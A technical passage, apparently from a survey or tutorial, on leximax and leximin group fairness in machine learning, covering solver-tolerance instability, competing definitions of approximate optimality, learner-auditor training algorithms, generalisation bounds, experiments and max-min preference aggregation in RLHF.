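$$L_1 = 0.5 + 2aw, \qquad L_2 = 0.5(1 - w), \qquad L_3 = 0.5w.$$

Any weight on $h_2$ raises the largest loss above 0.5, so the leximax optimum is $h_1$ alone. If a rounding error or a limited sample leads the developer to set the bound on the largest loss at $0.5 + a$, then $w$ can be as high as 1/2. Minimizing the second-largest loss in the second stage then gives the even mixture, with losses $(0.5 + a,\ 0.25,\ 0.25)$, and leaves only one option for the third stage. An arbitrarily small error $a$ therefore raises the third-largest loss from 0 to 0.25.

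The second-largest loss, by contrast, fell from 0.5 to 0.25. A looser bound on the largest loss gives the second stage more options, so its minimum cannot rise. The third stage must also satisfy a bound set by the second stage's result, and a lower result makes that bound tighter. So if every stage comes within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, the two largest losses are each at most $\varepsilon$ above their values at the exact optimum. Only losses from the third-largest down can rise by more than $\varepsilon$.

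Even with two groups, a small estimation error can change the answer completely. In the earlier example from Henzinger and colleagues, expressed as losses, the options are (0.99, 0.99) and (1, 0). Exact leximax picks the first, but an error of 0.01 in the estimates would make the second a plausible optimum too.

It is debatable whether the even mixture is a worse choice than $h_1$. If $a = 0.001$, the mixture lowers group 2's loss by 0.25, raises group 3's by the same amount and raises group 1's by only 0.001. Someone who accepts leximax but doesn't care about a thousandth should prefer the mixture. But the developer never decided to ignore differences that small, and running the same code with a tighter tolerance could bring group 3's loss back to zero.

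### Lexicographic stability

Abernethy and colleagues analyse a sequential method with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Stage $k$ returns any option whose $k$th-largest loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible, given that no earlier rank may get worse than it was at the previous stage. They work with utilities, but with the signs reversed their result is that $x$ is a possible output exactly when, for every rank $k$,

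$$x_{(k)} \le \min\{\, z_{(k)} : z \text{ is available and } z_{(i)} \le x_{(i)} \text{ for every } i < k \,\} + \varepsilon.$$

One way to compare an output with the leximax optimum $x^*$ is to find the rank where the output is worse by the greatest amount, ignoring ranks where it is better. A set of loss vectors is *lexicographically stable* if, for every $\delta > 0$, some positive tolerance guarantees that every possible output is less than $\delta$ worse than the optimum at every rank.

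The line segment formed by the mixtures of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is stable. With tolerance $\varepsilon$, the weight on $h_2$ can't exceed $\varepsilon/2a$, so the third-largest loss can't exceed $\varepsilon/4a$. For a fixed $a$, this bound shrinks to zero with $\varepsilon$, but the tolerance may have to be very small. If $a = 0.001$, keeping the third-largest loss below 0.01 requires a tolerance below 0.00004.

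Diana and colleagues' example therefore shows something weaker than instability. A set of options is unstable if the method can go badly wrong on it at every positive tolerance. In the example, the set depends on the tolerance: for each tolerance, setting $a$ equal to it gives a set on which the method can go badly wrong.

A compact set is stable if only one of its loss vectors minimises the largest loss. As the tolerance shrinks, the outputs can only approach a vector that attains this minimum, and the leximax optimum is the only one. The segment meets this condition, as do the models with strictly convex group losses discussed earlier.

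Abernethy and colleagues prove that every polytope is stable too, even if many vectors tie on the largest loss. In a simplified version of their argument, if a polytope were unstable, some outputs with ever smaller tolerances would approach a vector $\hat{x}$ other than the optimum $x^*$. We list the groups from the largest loss under $\hat{x}$ to the smallest, ordering ties by their losses under $x^*$. Let group $k$ be the first whose loss differs between the two vectors. By the midpoint argument that proved uniqueness, group $k$ and all later groups have losses strictly below $\hat{x}_k$ under $x^*$. Moving from $\hat{x}$ towards $x^*$ therefore leaves the first $k-1$ groups' losses unchanged and brings all the others below $\hat{x}_k$.

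A polytope has finitely many faces, all flat. The faces that touch $\hat{x}$ can't block a move in this direction from $\hat{x}$ or a nearby point, and the other faces are some distance away. Some fixed fraction of the move is therefore possible from every output close enough to $\hat{x}$. Making that partial move would lower the output's $k$th-largest loss by a fixed amount without raising any earlier one, so the method can't return such an output once the tolerance is smaller than that amount.

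The theorem covers random mixtures of any finite list of models, but it doesn't give the tolerance that a particular polytope needs. The segment shows that this tolerance can be extremely small.

### A convex set on which every tolerance fails

Curved sets can be unstable even if they are compact and convex. In an example by Abernethy and colleagues, the first utility lies between −1 and 0, the other two lie between 0 and 1, and

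$$x_1(x_3 - 1) \ge x_2^2.$$

The leximin optimum is (0, 0, 1). But for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the method with tolerance $\varepsilon$ can return $(-\varepsilon^2,\ \varepsilon/2,\ 3/4)$, whose last entry stays at 3/4 instead of approaching 1 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

To turn this into a problem about losses, let each loss be one minus the utility. Group 1's loss then lies between 1 and 2, the other two lie between 0 and 1, and the condition becomes

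$$(L_1 - 1)\,L_3 \ge (1 - L_2)^2.$$

If every stage is solved exactly, the first stage sets $L_1 = 1$. The left side is then zero, so $L_2$ must be 1, but $L_3$ can fall to 0. The optimum is (1, 1, 0).

With a tolerance, the method can return $(1 + \varepsilon^2,\ 1 - \varepsilon/2,\ 1/4)$ instead. Group 1 always has the largest loss, and $1 + \varepsilon^2$ is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum. If $L_1$ is at most $1 + \varepsilon^2$, then $(1 - L_2)^2$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$, so $L_2$ is at least $1 - \varepsilon$, and $1 - \varepsilon/2$ is within tolerance at the second stage. At the third stage,

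$$L_3 \ge \frac{(1 - L_2)^2}{L_1 - 1} \ge \frac{(\varepsilon/2)^2}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{1}{4},$$

so 1/4 is the best that this stage can achieve. A smaller tolerance shrinks the numerator and the denominator together and leaves the ratio unchanged.

The argument used for polytopes fails here because the boundary is curved. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the outputs approach (1, 1, 1/4). At that limit, group 3's loss could fall to 0 without raising any other group's loss, but at each output it can't fall at all unless another group's loss rises. A developer who trains models with continuous parameters may face a curved set of loss vectors, so a unique optimum doesn't guarantee stability.

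Without convexity, a small tolerance can move the solution far from the optimum, even when the feasible set is just two line segments. In a three-group version of another of Abernethy and colleagues' examples, one segment runs from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0.5), and the other continues from there to (1.5, 0.75, 0.5). The optimum is (1, 1, 0). A small tolerance $\varepsilon$ on the largest loss also allows $(1 + \varepsilon,\ 1 - \varepsilon/2,\ 0.5)$ on the second segment. The second-largest loss at this point is lower than any on the first segment, so later stages can't return to the first segment, and the third-largest loss stays at 0.5 instead of falling to 0.

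### What counts as approximately optimal

The obvious definition of an approximate optimum is *componentwise closeness*, which requires the loss at every rank to be at most $\varepsilon$ above its value at the exact optimum. Diana and colleagues call this definition flawed because a method that slightly misjudges the largest loss can choose the even mixture, which fails the test. Hartman and colleagues object that the definition also accepts poor options. Suppose the optimal utilities are (1, 2, 3) and (0.9, 1000, 1000) is also available. With a 10% tolerance, (0.9, 1.8, 2.7) counts as close to optimal, although the available alternative gives the worst-off person just as much and everyone else hundreds of times more.

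Henzinger and colleagues' *trade-off* definition relaxes the theorem about ranks. An option passes if every alternative that lowers the loss at some rank by more than $\varepsilon$ also raises it at an earlier rank. This condition is the same as the formula for the sequential method's possible outputs, so the options that pass are exactly those outputs. Henzinger and colleagues also prove that the definition is equivalent to eliminating options in stages, with some slack between 0 and $\varepsilon$ at each stage.

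Diana and colleagues' own definition is also *recursive*, but it allows a different slack for each model. This makes it much more permissive. Consider three options adapted from Henzinger and colleagues, with a tolerance of 0.01:

| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9000 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.8999 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.8900 | 0.80 |

B is better than A for both groups, by 0.60 for group 2. The recursive definition nevertheless accepts A, because it allows the full slack of 0.01 to be applied to A and none to B. B then drops out at the first stage, and A ties with C at the second. The trade-off definition rejects A. According to Henzinger and colleagues, the algorithms that Diana and colleagues propose satisfy this stricter definition.

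However, the trade-off definition is fragile when the losses are noisy. A measurement error of 0.0002, fifty times smaller than the tolerance, could raise B's largest loss to 0.9001. B would then appear worse than A at the first rank, so A would pass even though it is really worse for everyone.

One might try to fix this by also ignoring increases of up to $\varepsilon$ at earlier ranks, which gives a *significant trade-off* definition. Henzinger and colleagues show that this definition can reject every option. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, their example becomes P (1.00, 0.38), Q (0.99, 0.42), R (0.98, 0.46) and S (0.97, 0.50), where each pair gives the largest and second-largest losses. R eliminates S because it lowers the second-largest loss by 0.04 and raises the largest by only 0.01. Q eliminates R and P eliminates Q in the same way. But S eliminates P because it lowers the largest loss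 by 0.03.

The *significant recursive* definition from Henzinger and colleagues avoids the cycle by working in stages and keeping every option within $\varepsilon$ of the best one remaining. In the example, the first stage keeps Q, R and S, and the second keeps only Q, which eliminates the exact optimum, S. Henzinger and colleagues intend this, because they want a rule that ignores trivial differences. For instance, a tolerance of 0.01 reverses the exact leximax choice between (0.99, 0.99) and (1, 0). The tolerance is then a judgement about which differences matter morally, not an allowance for solver error. Hartman and colleagues reject a multiplicative version of this definition because they want the exact optimum always to count as approximately optimal.

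Their own definition combines a *multiplicative and an additive* error. For utilities, an option $x$ fails if some alternative $y$ does at least as well at every earlier rank and has

$$y_k > \frac{x_k + \varepsilon}{\alpha}$$

at rank $k$, counting from the smallest utility. With $\alpha = 1$ this is the trade-off definition. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, suppose the options are (1, 10, 15), (1, 40, 60) and (2, 20, 30). The third is the exact optimum. The second also passes, because its lowest utility is half the best possible, but the first fails because the second offers 40 in place of its 10.

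*Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* uses a *scaled-optimum* definition, which *Fairly Wired* also adopts and attributes to the same line of work. An option passes if leximin ranks it at least as high as every available utility vector multiplied by $\alpha$. This standard is easier to meet, but it may protect only the worst-off, because a leximin comparison stops at the first difference. In the electricity example with optimal utilities (1, 0.5, 0.5), the scaled optimum for $\alpha = 0.9$ is (0.9, 0.45, 0.45). Connecting all three households 46% of the time would pass, although household 1 could have had power all the time.

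In the table below, $\delta$ is the largest error in any group's measured loss or utility, and an exact optimum is assumed to exist.

| Definition | Does a solution always exist? | What it promises | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Componentwise | Yes | No rank is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than at the exact optimum | Can fail badly, because the optimum itself can jump |
| Recursive, with slack varying by model | Yes | The largest loss is within twice the tolerance of its minimum, but lower ranks may be needlessly bad | Still holds, with a larger tolerance |
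| Trade-off | Yes | Lowering any rank by more than $\varepsilon$ means raising an earlier one | Can fail however small $\delta$ is |
| Significant trade-off | No | Lowering any rank by more than $\varepsilon$ means raising an earlier one by more than $\varepsilon$ | With suitably adjusted margins, a solution passes the plain trade-off test on the true losses |
| Significant recursive | Yes, but perhaps not the exact optimum | Each rank is within $\varepsilon$ of the best among the options still remaining | Still holds, with slack between $\varepsilon - 2\delta$ and $\varepsilon + 2\delta$ |
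| Multiplicative and additive | Yes | The worst-off get at least $\alpha$ times the best possible minimum, less $\varepsilon$, and a similar trade-off applies at later ranks | Can fail however small $\delta$ is |
| Scaled optimum | Yes | The worst-off get at least $\alpha$ times the best possible minimum, and later ranks may get no protection | The promise to the worst-off weakens by at most $2\delta$ |

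All these guarantees apply to ranks, so a particular group's loss may still be far from its loss under exact leximax.

### Why two theorems about the same method seem to conflict

Hartman and colleagues prove that the sequential method tolerates approximate solvers well. If the solver reaches at least $\alpha$ times the best value minus $\varepsilon$ at every stage, the output is approximately optimal by their definition, with

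$$\text{factor } \frac{\alpha^2}{1 - \alpha + \alpha^2} \quad \text{and additive error } \frac{\varepsilon}{1 - \alpha + \alpha^2}.$$

A solver with an approximation factor of 0.9 gives an overall factor of about 0.89. A purely additive error doesn't grow, however many groups there are. Abernethy and colleagues prove that on some sets the output can stay far from the optimum at every positive tolerance.

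Both theorems are correct because they define closeness differently. Abernethy and colleagues explain in an appendix that their definition is componentwise, while Hartman and colleagues' definition with $\alpha = 1$ is the trade-off one. In the curved set, no change can lower the third-largest loss of $(1 + \varepsilon^2,\ 1 - \varepsilon/2,\ 1/4)$ without raising one of the two larger losses. The output therefore passes the trade-off test, even though its third-largest loss is 1/4 above the optimum's.

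Neither definition implies the other. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* illustrates this by adapting an example of Abernethy and colleagues, with four options, utilities in ascending order and $\alpha = 0.9$:

| Utilities | Componentwise | Hartman and colleagues' definition | Scaled optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 100) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| (9, 9, 90) | Passes | Fails | Passes |
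| (9, 50, 50) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| (8, 1000, 1000) | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The second option is within 10% of the optimum at every rank. The third gives the worst-off person the same 9 but the next person 50 instead of 9, so it ranks above the second under leximin. It still fails the componentwise test because its highest utility is half the optimum's.

The drop from 0.9 to 0.89 comes from the linear programmes that bound sums. Suppose two people share at most 200 and the first can receive at most 100. A solver with a factor of 0.9 may report 90 at the first stage instead of 100, and then return (94.5, 94.5) at the second. But (94.5, 105.5) is also available, and 94.5 is less than 90% of 105.5, so the output narrowly misses a factor of 0.9 but meets the guaranteed 0.89.

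A developer who wants to claim that group losses are close to those of the exact optimum, even if only rank by rank, needs componentwise closeness. The trade-off definition is enough to claim that no rank can improve much without making an earlier rank worse. On a stable set, a small enough tolerance supports both claims.

### Varying the tolerance

A developer can look for instability by solving the problem several times with smaller and smaller tolerances and watching the lower-ranked losses. One simple way is to add the tolerance to the bound on the largest loss and solve the later stages as accurately as possible. For the segment with $a = 0.001$ and for the curved set, this gives:

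| Tolerance on the largest loss | Segment | Curved set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.501, 0.250, 0.250) | (1.01, 0.905, 0.905) |
| 0.001 | (0.501, 0.250, 0.250) | (1.001, 0.969, 0.969) |
| 0.0001 | (0.5001, 0.475, 0.025) | (1.0001, 0.990, 0.990) |
| 0.00001 | (0.50001, 0.4975, 0.0025) | (1.00001, 0.997, 0.997) |
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

On the segment, the first two runs agree exactly, so a developer who stopped there would think the answer was settled. The third-largest loss falls towards zero only when the tolerance drops well below $a$. On the curved set, that loss rises towards 1, the worst possible value, as the tolerance shrinks, then jumps to 0 when the tolerance is exactly zero. Using the whole tolerance at the first stage gives an even worse output than the one with 1/4 in the last place. No numerical solver uses a tolerance of exactly zero, so a developer could never find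 the true optimum from these runs alone.

The largest loss barely changes in either column, so reporting only the worst case would hide the problem. Bouaachra (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimax Load Balancing for T-Adaptive Segment Routing*, makes a related point about planning routes through a network during scheduled maintenance. Two plans can have the same maximum link load even though the first brings one link close to saturation and the second brings many. The second leaves less spare capacity for forecast errors and unexpected failures. With finitely many plans, a small enough tolerance always gives the exact optimum, but the gaps between loads may be too small for a solver to resolve.

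If the lower-ranked losses keep changing, the developer should decide how large a difference in the worst loss is worth acting on, and report that tolerance with the result. The significant recursive definition can then turn the decision into a rule. For a short list of finished models, the tolerance at which the choice changes is easy to find. Among M1, M2 and M3 from the first example, the rule selects M2 at any tolerance below 0.05. At 0.05, M3 also passes the first stage, because its largest loss is 0.35 and the smallest is 0.30, and the rule then selects M3 at the second stage for its loss of 0.05. If group 1 has only 100 people in the test data, an error rate of 30% has a standard error of about 0.046, which is nearly as large as the 0.05 difference that decides between M2 and M3.

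## Learning a leximax-optimal model from data

The linear programmes for mixtures need a list of finished models and their exact losses. A developer who is still training a model has neither, because the training method could produce infinitely many models and a sample gives only estimates of their losses. Diana and colleagues designed an algorithm for this case that keeps the stages of the sequential method but replaces each linear programme with a repeated game that needs only weighted training and a sort.

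### The learner and the auditor

Stage $j$ looks for the smallest achievable sum of the $j$ largest losses, $\eta_j$, while keeping the smaller sums within the targets $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_{j-1}$ from earlier stages. The algorithm turns these constraints into penalties. For a model $h$ with group losses $L_i(h)$, the *Lagrangian* is

$$\mathcal{L}_j(h, \eta_j, \lambda) = \eta_j + \sum_{r=1}^{j} \sum_{|S| = r} \lambda_S \Big( \sum_{i \in S} L_i(h) - \eta_r \Big),$$

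where $\lambda_S \ge 0$ is the price of exceeding the target for the set of groups $S$. A *learner* chooses $h$ and $\eta_j$ to make this expression small, and an *auditor* chooses the prices to make it large. The prices may add up to at most a budget $B$, since otherwise the auditor could raise the penalty for a violation without limit.

Each round has three steps:

1. The learner proposes a model and a target $\eta_j$.
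2. The auditor sorts the model's group losses from largest to smallest and compares the running totals with $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_j$. If no total is too large, it sets every price to zero. Otherwise it finds the rank $r$ with the largest excess and spends the whole budget on the $r$ worst-off groups.
3. The learner adjusts its model to lower the losses of those groups, and adjusts its target.

The penalty is linear in the multipliers, so the auditor can do no better than to put all the weight on the most violated constraint. The learner's task is simple too, because the groups in the auditor's set all get weight $B$ and the others get none. The learner raises its target when the auditor picks a set of $j$ groups and lowers it otherwise.

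The two earlier models have losses (0.40, 0.30, 0.10) and (0.40, 0.10, 0.20). Suppose that at stage 2, with $\eta_1 = 0.40$, the learner proposes an even mixture, with losses (0.40, 0.20, 0.15), and a target of 0.55. The running totals are 0.40 and 0.60, so the auditor puts its budget on groups 1 and 2. The learner responds by moving towards the second model, which is better for group 2. If it moves all the way, groups 1 and 3 become the two worst off, so the auditor switches to them and the learner moves back towards the first model. The proposals can keep oscillating, but their average approaches the exact optimum, a weight of 1/3 on the first model.

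A player's *regret* is how much worse its choices did in total than the best single choice in hindsight. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire proved in 1996 that if the learner's regret per round shrinks to zero and the auditor always gives its best reply, the average play approaches an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. Averaging works because an equilibrium of this game solves the stage.

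If neither player could gain more than $\nu$, the learner's target is at most $2\nu$ above the best achievable value given the earlier targets. The model then exceeds each target by at most $(jM + 2\nu)/B$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss on one example. Diana and colleagues set $\nu = \alpha/2$ and $B = (\alpha + jM)/\alpha$, which makes both errors at most $\alpha$. These errors apply to sums of losses, and the paper leaves open exactly how they relate to a tolerance of $\alpha$ on individual ranks.

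The theorem compares the result with models that meet all the earlier targets exactly. If one of those targets is slightly too low, there may be no such model, and the theorem gives no guarantee for that stage. An implementer can prevent this by raising the targets after each stage to the running totals that the stage's model reaches, though this adds a little slack.

### Gradient descent for regression

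In regression, after each reply from the auditor, the learner takes a gradient step on its parameters to lower the weighted loss. If the step leaves the permitted set, the learner moves to the nearest point in the set. It updates $\eta_j$ in the same way. At the end of the stage, it averages the parameters from all the rounds into a single model. Because the loss is convex in the parameters, this model's loss for each group is no higher than that group's average loss over the rounds.

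The parameters must lie in a convex, compact set of diameter $D$, and the gradient of the loss on any example must have length at most $G$. Stage $j$ then needs at most

$$T_j = \frac{4j^2 (GD + M)^2 (2\alpha + jM)^2}{\alpha^4}$$

rounds. If $GD$ and $M$ are both 1 and the tolerance $\alpha$ is 0.1, that is 230,400 gradient steps for the first stage and about 14.7 million for the third. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 multiplies the first stage's steps by more than 7,000.

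### Randomised models for classification

A classifier's error rate is not convex in its parameters, so averaging parameters could give a bad classifier. Diana and colleagues therefore let the learner choose a probability distribution over classifiers, whose expected loss is linear in the probabilities. There may be too many classifiers to store a probability for each, so the learner uses *Follow the Perturbed Leader*. In each round, it adds up the penalties the auditor has set so far for misclassifying each person, adds random noise to these sums, and trains a classifier to minimise the total penalty. Without the noise, a small change in the penalties could make the learner switch back and forth between two classifiers, and its regret might never become small.

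The noise implies a distribution over classifiers but doesn't reveal its probabilities. The learner estimates them by training $m$ classifiers per round, each with fresh noise. The final output is a list of $m$ classifiers sampled from all the rounds, and the user picks one at random for each decision. With $N$ people, $n$ groups, a smallest group of $N_{\min}$ people and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the counts for stage $j$ are

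$$T_j = \frac{N^3}{N_{\min}^2} \left( \frac{16\,(j + 2\alpha)}{\alpha^2} \right)^2, \qquad m_j = 128\, n^2 \left( \frac{j + 2\alpha}{\alpha^2} \right)^2 \ln \frac{4jnT_j}{\delta}.$$

With 1,000 people in three groups (the smallest has 100), a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, the first stage takes about 370 billion rounds, each with about 530 million training runs.

### What "oracle-efficient" promises

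Diana and colleagues call their algorithms *oracle-efficient*, meaning that they use ordinary training as a subroutine, the "oracle", and the number of calls to it grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. As the last example shows, that number can still be far too large to be practical. It comes from a worst-case proof, and a real run might converge much sooner, but the proof provides no rule for stopping early.

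The term also does not imply that the subroutine is efficient. Finding the classifier with the fewest weighted mistakes is intractable for most model classes, so developers minimise a convex substitute such as the logistic loss. The guarantee then no longer covers the error rate. For linear or logistic regression, where the loss of interest is convex, the gradient version needs no oracle and runs in polynomial time.

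Minimax training takes much less computation than leximax training. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) reverses the roles of the learner and the auditor. The learner fully trains a new model in every round, while the auditor adjusts gradually, multiplying each group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's loss. With $n$ groups, after $\ln n / (2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, the largest group loss of the mixture of all the models is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For three groups and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this takes 55 training runs. An auditor for the full ordering would have to maintain a weight for every set of groups, so in the lexicographic algorithm the auditor replies directly and the learner adjusts gradually.

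At the first stage, a developer can check convergence without relying on either formula. For any group weights that add up to 1, no model's largest group loss can be below the lowest achievable weighted average loss. One more exact training run with the auditor's average weights therefore gives a lower bound on the largest loss, and the developer can stop when the current model's largest loss is close to that bound.

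### From the sample to the population

Suppose a sample is large enough that, with high probability, every model's sample loss for every group is within $\beta$ of its population loss. This property, called *uniform convergence*, implies that a minimax model on the sample is nearly minimax on the population, but proving the analogous result for leximax requires a further argument.

The two models from the discussion of tolerances show why. Their true losses are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and $(0.5 + 2a,\ 0,\ 0.5)$, and the leximax optimum is the first model alone. Suppose the sample losses are exact except that group 1's loss under the second model is 0.5. The even mixture then has sample losses of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and is leximax-optimal on the sample. Its true third-largest loss is 0.25, compared with 0 for the true optimum, even though no sample loss differs from the true loss by more than $2a$.

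Diana and colleagues' generalisation theorem avoids this problem by using their recursive definition of an approximate optimum, which allows each model a different slack. The proof adds each model's own estimation error to its slack, so that the same models remain after each stage on the population as on the sample. A model that is approximately optimal for the first $\ell$ ranks on the sample, with tolerance $\alpha$, is then approximately optimal on the population with tolerance $\alpha + 2\ell\beta$. But the definition is so permissive that it accepts the even mixture in the example, so the theorem doesn't show that the model's group losses are close to those of the true leximax optimum.

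For classifiers, the tolerance at most doubles if the smallest group has on the order of

$$\frac{\ell^2 \left( d \ln N + \ln(n/\delta) \right)}{\alpha^2}$$

people, where $d$ is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how many different patterns the class of classifiers can fit. The theorem leaves the constant unspecified, so this shows how the requirement grows without giving an actual sample size. Halving the tolerance quadruples it, and covering ten ranks takes a hundred times as many people as covering one. The factor $\ell^2$ appears because the algorithm works with sums, and a sum of $\ell$ losses can be wrong by $\ell\beta$. A second version of the theorem, for individual ranks, has a tolerance of only $\alpha + 2\beta$.

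Every group must meet the requirement, so even a very large sample may not be enough if one group in it is small. The theorem also assumes that the sample comes from the population on which the developer will use the model.

### Experiments on the worst-off group

The lexicographic paper has no experiments, and there seems to be no later published test of its algorithm on real data. The available evidence is about minimax training, which corresponds to the first stage.

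Martinez and colleagues compared average-loss training with their minimax method on four datasets. The Adult and German Credit rows below are for logistic regression, and the other two are for neural networks.

| Data | Groups defined by | Measure | Worst-off group, average-loss training | Worst-off group, minimax training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (deaths in intensive care) | Age, ethnicity and outcome | Accuracy | 19.0% | 72.6% |
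| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | Diagnosis | Brier score, lower is better | 1.38 | 0.56 |
| Adult (income) | Sex and ethnicity | Accuracy | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| German Credit | Sex | Accuracy | 70.7% | 71.6% |

The two large gains were on datasets where the groups depend on the answer the model has to predict. In MIMIC-III, patients who died are in different groups from patients who survived. Average-loss training did well overall by predicting survival for nearly everyone. Minimax training corrected this by accepting more false alarms, which lowered overall accuracy from 89.5% to 76.2%. Sampling the groups at equal rates raised the worst-off group's accuracy to 66.8%, so most of the gain did not require minimax training. When the groups were demographic, the gains were no larger than the variation between data splits.

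Diana and colleagues tested minimax training on six datasets, mostly comparing it with methods that equalise error rates. On COMPAS, which records arrests in a Florida county, minimax training kept the highest group error to about 0.325, and some groups had errors as low as 0.295. The equal-error method gave every group an error of 0.38 or 0.39. On data about violent crime in 1,594 US communities, minimax training reduced the highest mean squared error of any group to just under 0.02. The paper gives a starting value of 0.3, but this looks too high beside the other figures and may be a misprint, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The error for mostly white communities rose from 0.005 almost to the new maximum.

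With all four groups that close together, the later stages of leximax would have changed little. They might matter more on the paper's data about bicycle rentals in Seoul, where the errors for autumn and winter stayed below the maximum. The model included each season as an input, so its winter predictions could change without affecting the other seasons, and many models could have the same largest error. The minimax algorithm never reduces a group's weight to zero, so it still puts some weight on predicting well in winter. Nobody has measured how much a leximax algorithm would improve the results.

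In a test on internet connections, the largest group error differed little between the training data (0.0022) and new data (0.0029), but the worst-off group was a different network protocol in each. A method that ranks all the groups would have the same uncertainty at later ranks whenever two groups' errors are close.

### When average-loss training is already enough

Several studies have found that minimax training rarely beats ordinary average-loss training for the worst-off group when the models are flexible. *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* (Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) proves that two conditions are enough to explain this. First, the groups do not overlap, and the model class can identify each person's group from the inputs. Second, the class can combine any two of its models, using one for some people and the other for everyone else.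 Decision trees of unlimited depth can do this by splitting on the group first.

Suppose the model with the lowest average loss had a higher loss on some group than the best model for that group. A combined model could use the group's best model for that group and the original model for everyone else. This combined model would belong to the class and have a lower average loss, which is a contradiction. So minimizing average loss gives every group its lowest achievable loss at once.

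If no available model has a smaller loss for any group than a given model, that model is leximax-optimal, because it minimizes the lower-ranked losses as well as the largest. The choice between raw losses, excess losses and relative improvements also doesn't matter, because the same model is best under all of them.

The result can fail badly for a simple class. Suppose an input $x$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the outcome is $x$ for group 1 and $-x$ for group 2, and 90% of people belong to group 1. A linear model that predicts $ax$ has a squared error of $(1-a)^2$ for group 1 and $(1+a)^2$ for group 2. Average-loss training gives $a = 0.8$, with losses of 0.04 and 3.24, and minimax training gives $a = 0$, with a loss of 1 for each group. Adding the group as a separate input to the linear model doesn't help, because the slope stays the same for both groups. A tree that splits on the group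 predicts perfectly for everyone.

Singh and colleagues tested the theorem on 36 datasets with five types of model, always including group membership as an input. On the training data, for every type except logistic regression, they could rule out that the worst-off group's log loss was higher by 0.01 or more under average-loss training than under minimax training. On new data, they could rule out a shortfall of one percentage point in accuracy for all five types.

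In most of these tests, Singh and colleagues could not establish that the two methods are equivalent, partly because the minimax algorithm sometimes did badly. It isn't guaranteed to converge when the loss isn't convex, and its neural networks were sometimes much less accurate. The tests also looked only at the worst-off group, so the two methods may still differ for other groups.

A developer can test the lower ranks directly by training a separate model for each group, even if law or policy forbids using those models. If the shared model does as well for every group as that group's own model, leximax cannot improve it on the training data, provided the separate training runs found the best models in the class. If the shared model does worse for some groups, a lexicographic method might help those groups. The developer should also compare the groups on new data, because a model flexible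 enough to memorise its training data can have almost no training loss for any group and still make many more errors on new data for some groups than for others.

### How far practice goes beyond the first stage

Most available tools optimise for the worst-off group but not the next worst-off. *OxonFair* (2024), a fairness toolkit, lets users maximise the lowest accuracy of any group. It also reports that existing minimax methods reach indistinguishable accuracy and differ only in speed. The relaxed algorithm of Diana and colleagues also takes account of the other groups by minimising overall error subject to a limit on the largest group error, but it ignores which groups benefit. The leximin refinement in *Maximin Relative Improvement* is an exception because it also compares the later ranks.

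Some methods for training language models also focus on the worst-off group. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model to earn high rewards. *MPO* (2025) argues that MaxMin-RLHF, the max-min method mentioned earlier, takes a lot of computation because it trains several reward models, and that competing objectives make its training unstable. Published methods of this kind appear to consider only the lowest reward, not the next lowest. *SPA* (2025) describes its approach as lexicographic, but only in the sense that harmlessness always comes before helpfulness.

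Using the full ordering would also require better data about preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, consider one response that gives everyone a utility of 2 and another that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both have the same average utility, but leximin ranks the first higher. If each person makes only one comparison, the data can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, because each response wins half the time in both cases. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the distribution of preferences.

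Comparisons still don't show how well off one group is relative to another. The usual reward model predicts each choice from the difference between two rewards, so adding a constant to all of one group's rewards doesn't change its predictions. Suppose group 1 gives responses A and B rewards of 1 and 0, and group 2 gives them 0 and 2. If the developer adds 3 to group 1's rewards, the lowest rewards are 0 for A and 2 for B, so max-min picks B. If the developer instead adds 3 to group 2's rewards, the lowest are 1 for A and 0 for B, so max-min picks A. Both versions fit the comparisons equally well, so max-min and leximin depend on where the developer sets each group's zero, for example at its average reward under the original model.

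For ordinary classifiers, a developer who also wants to minimise the second-highest group loss, and then each one after it, can partly do so with existing tools. A minimax run produces dozens of models with different group losses, and the linear programmes for mixtures can find the leximax-optimal way to randomise among them. This needs no further training, but the result is optimal only among mixtures of those models and is only as reliable as the estimated losses.

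## Replacing the ordering with one smooth objective

The sequential method and the learning algorithm based on it solve up to $n$ problems in a row, each with constraints from the ones before. It would be simpler to train once, on a single smooth objective whose minimiser is close to the leximax optimum. The usual candidate is the *exponential loss*,

$$E_c(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \exp(c\,x_i).$$

On a finite menu, this sum gives the leximax ranking once $c$ is large enough relative to the smallest gap between different losses. If models can be mixed or have continuous parameters, there is usually no smallest gap, so no single $c$ is large enough for every comparison. The minimiser may still approach a leximax optimum as $c$ grows.

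This is to be expected because a large $c$ magnifies differences between losses. At $c = 100$, a loss of 0.40 contributes about 22,000 times as much to the sum as a loss of 0.30, so the minimiser has to keep the largest loss low. If options have the same largest loss, their largest terms are equal, and the second-largest loss dominates the rest of the sum. The same reasoning applies at each later rank. But it does not cover options whose largest losses are almost equal, and these can make convergence slow or prevent it.

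### Group weights with an entropy penalty

Minimising the exponential loss is the same as minimising its logarithm divided by $c$, a function known as *log-sum-exp*:

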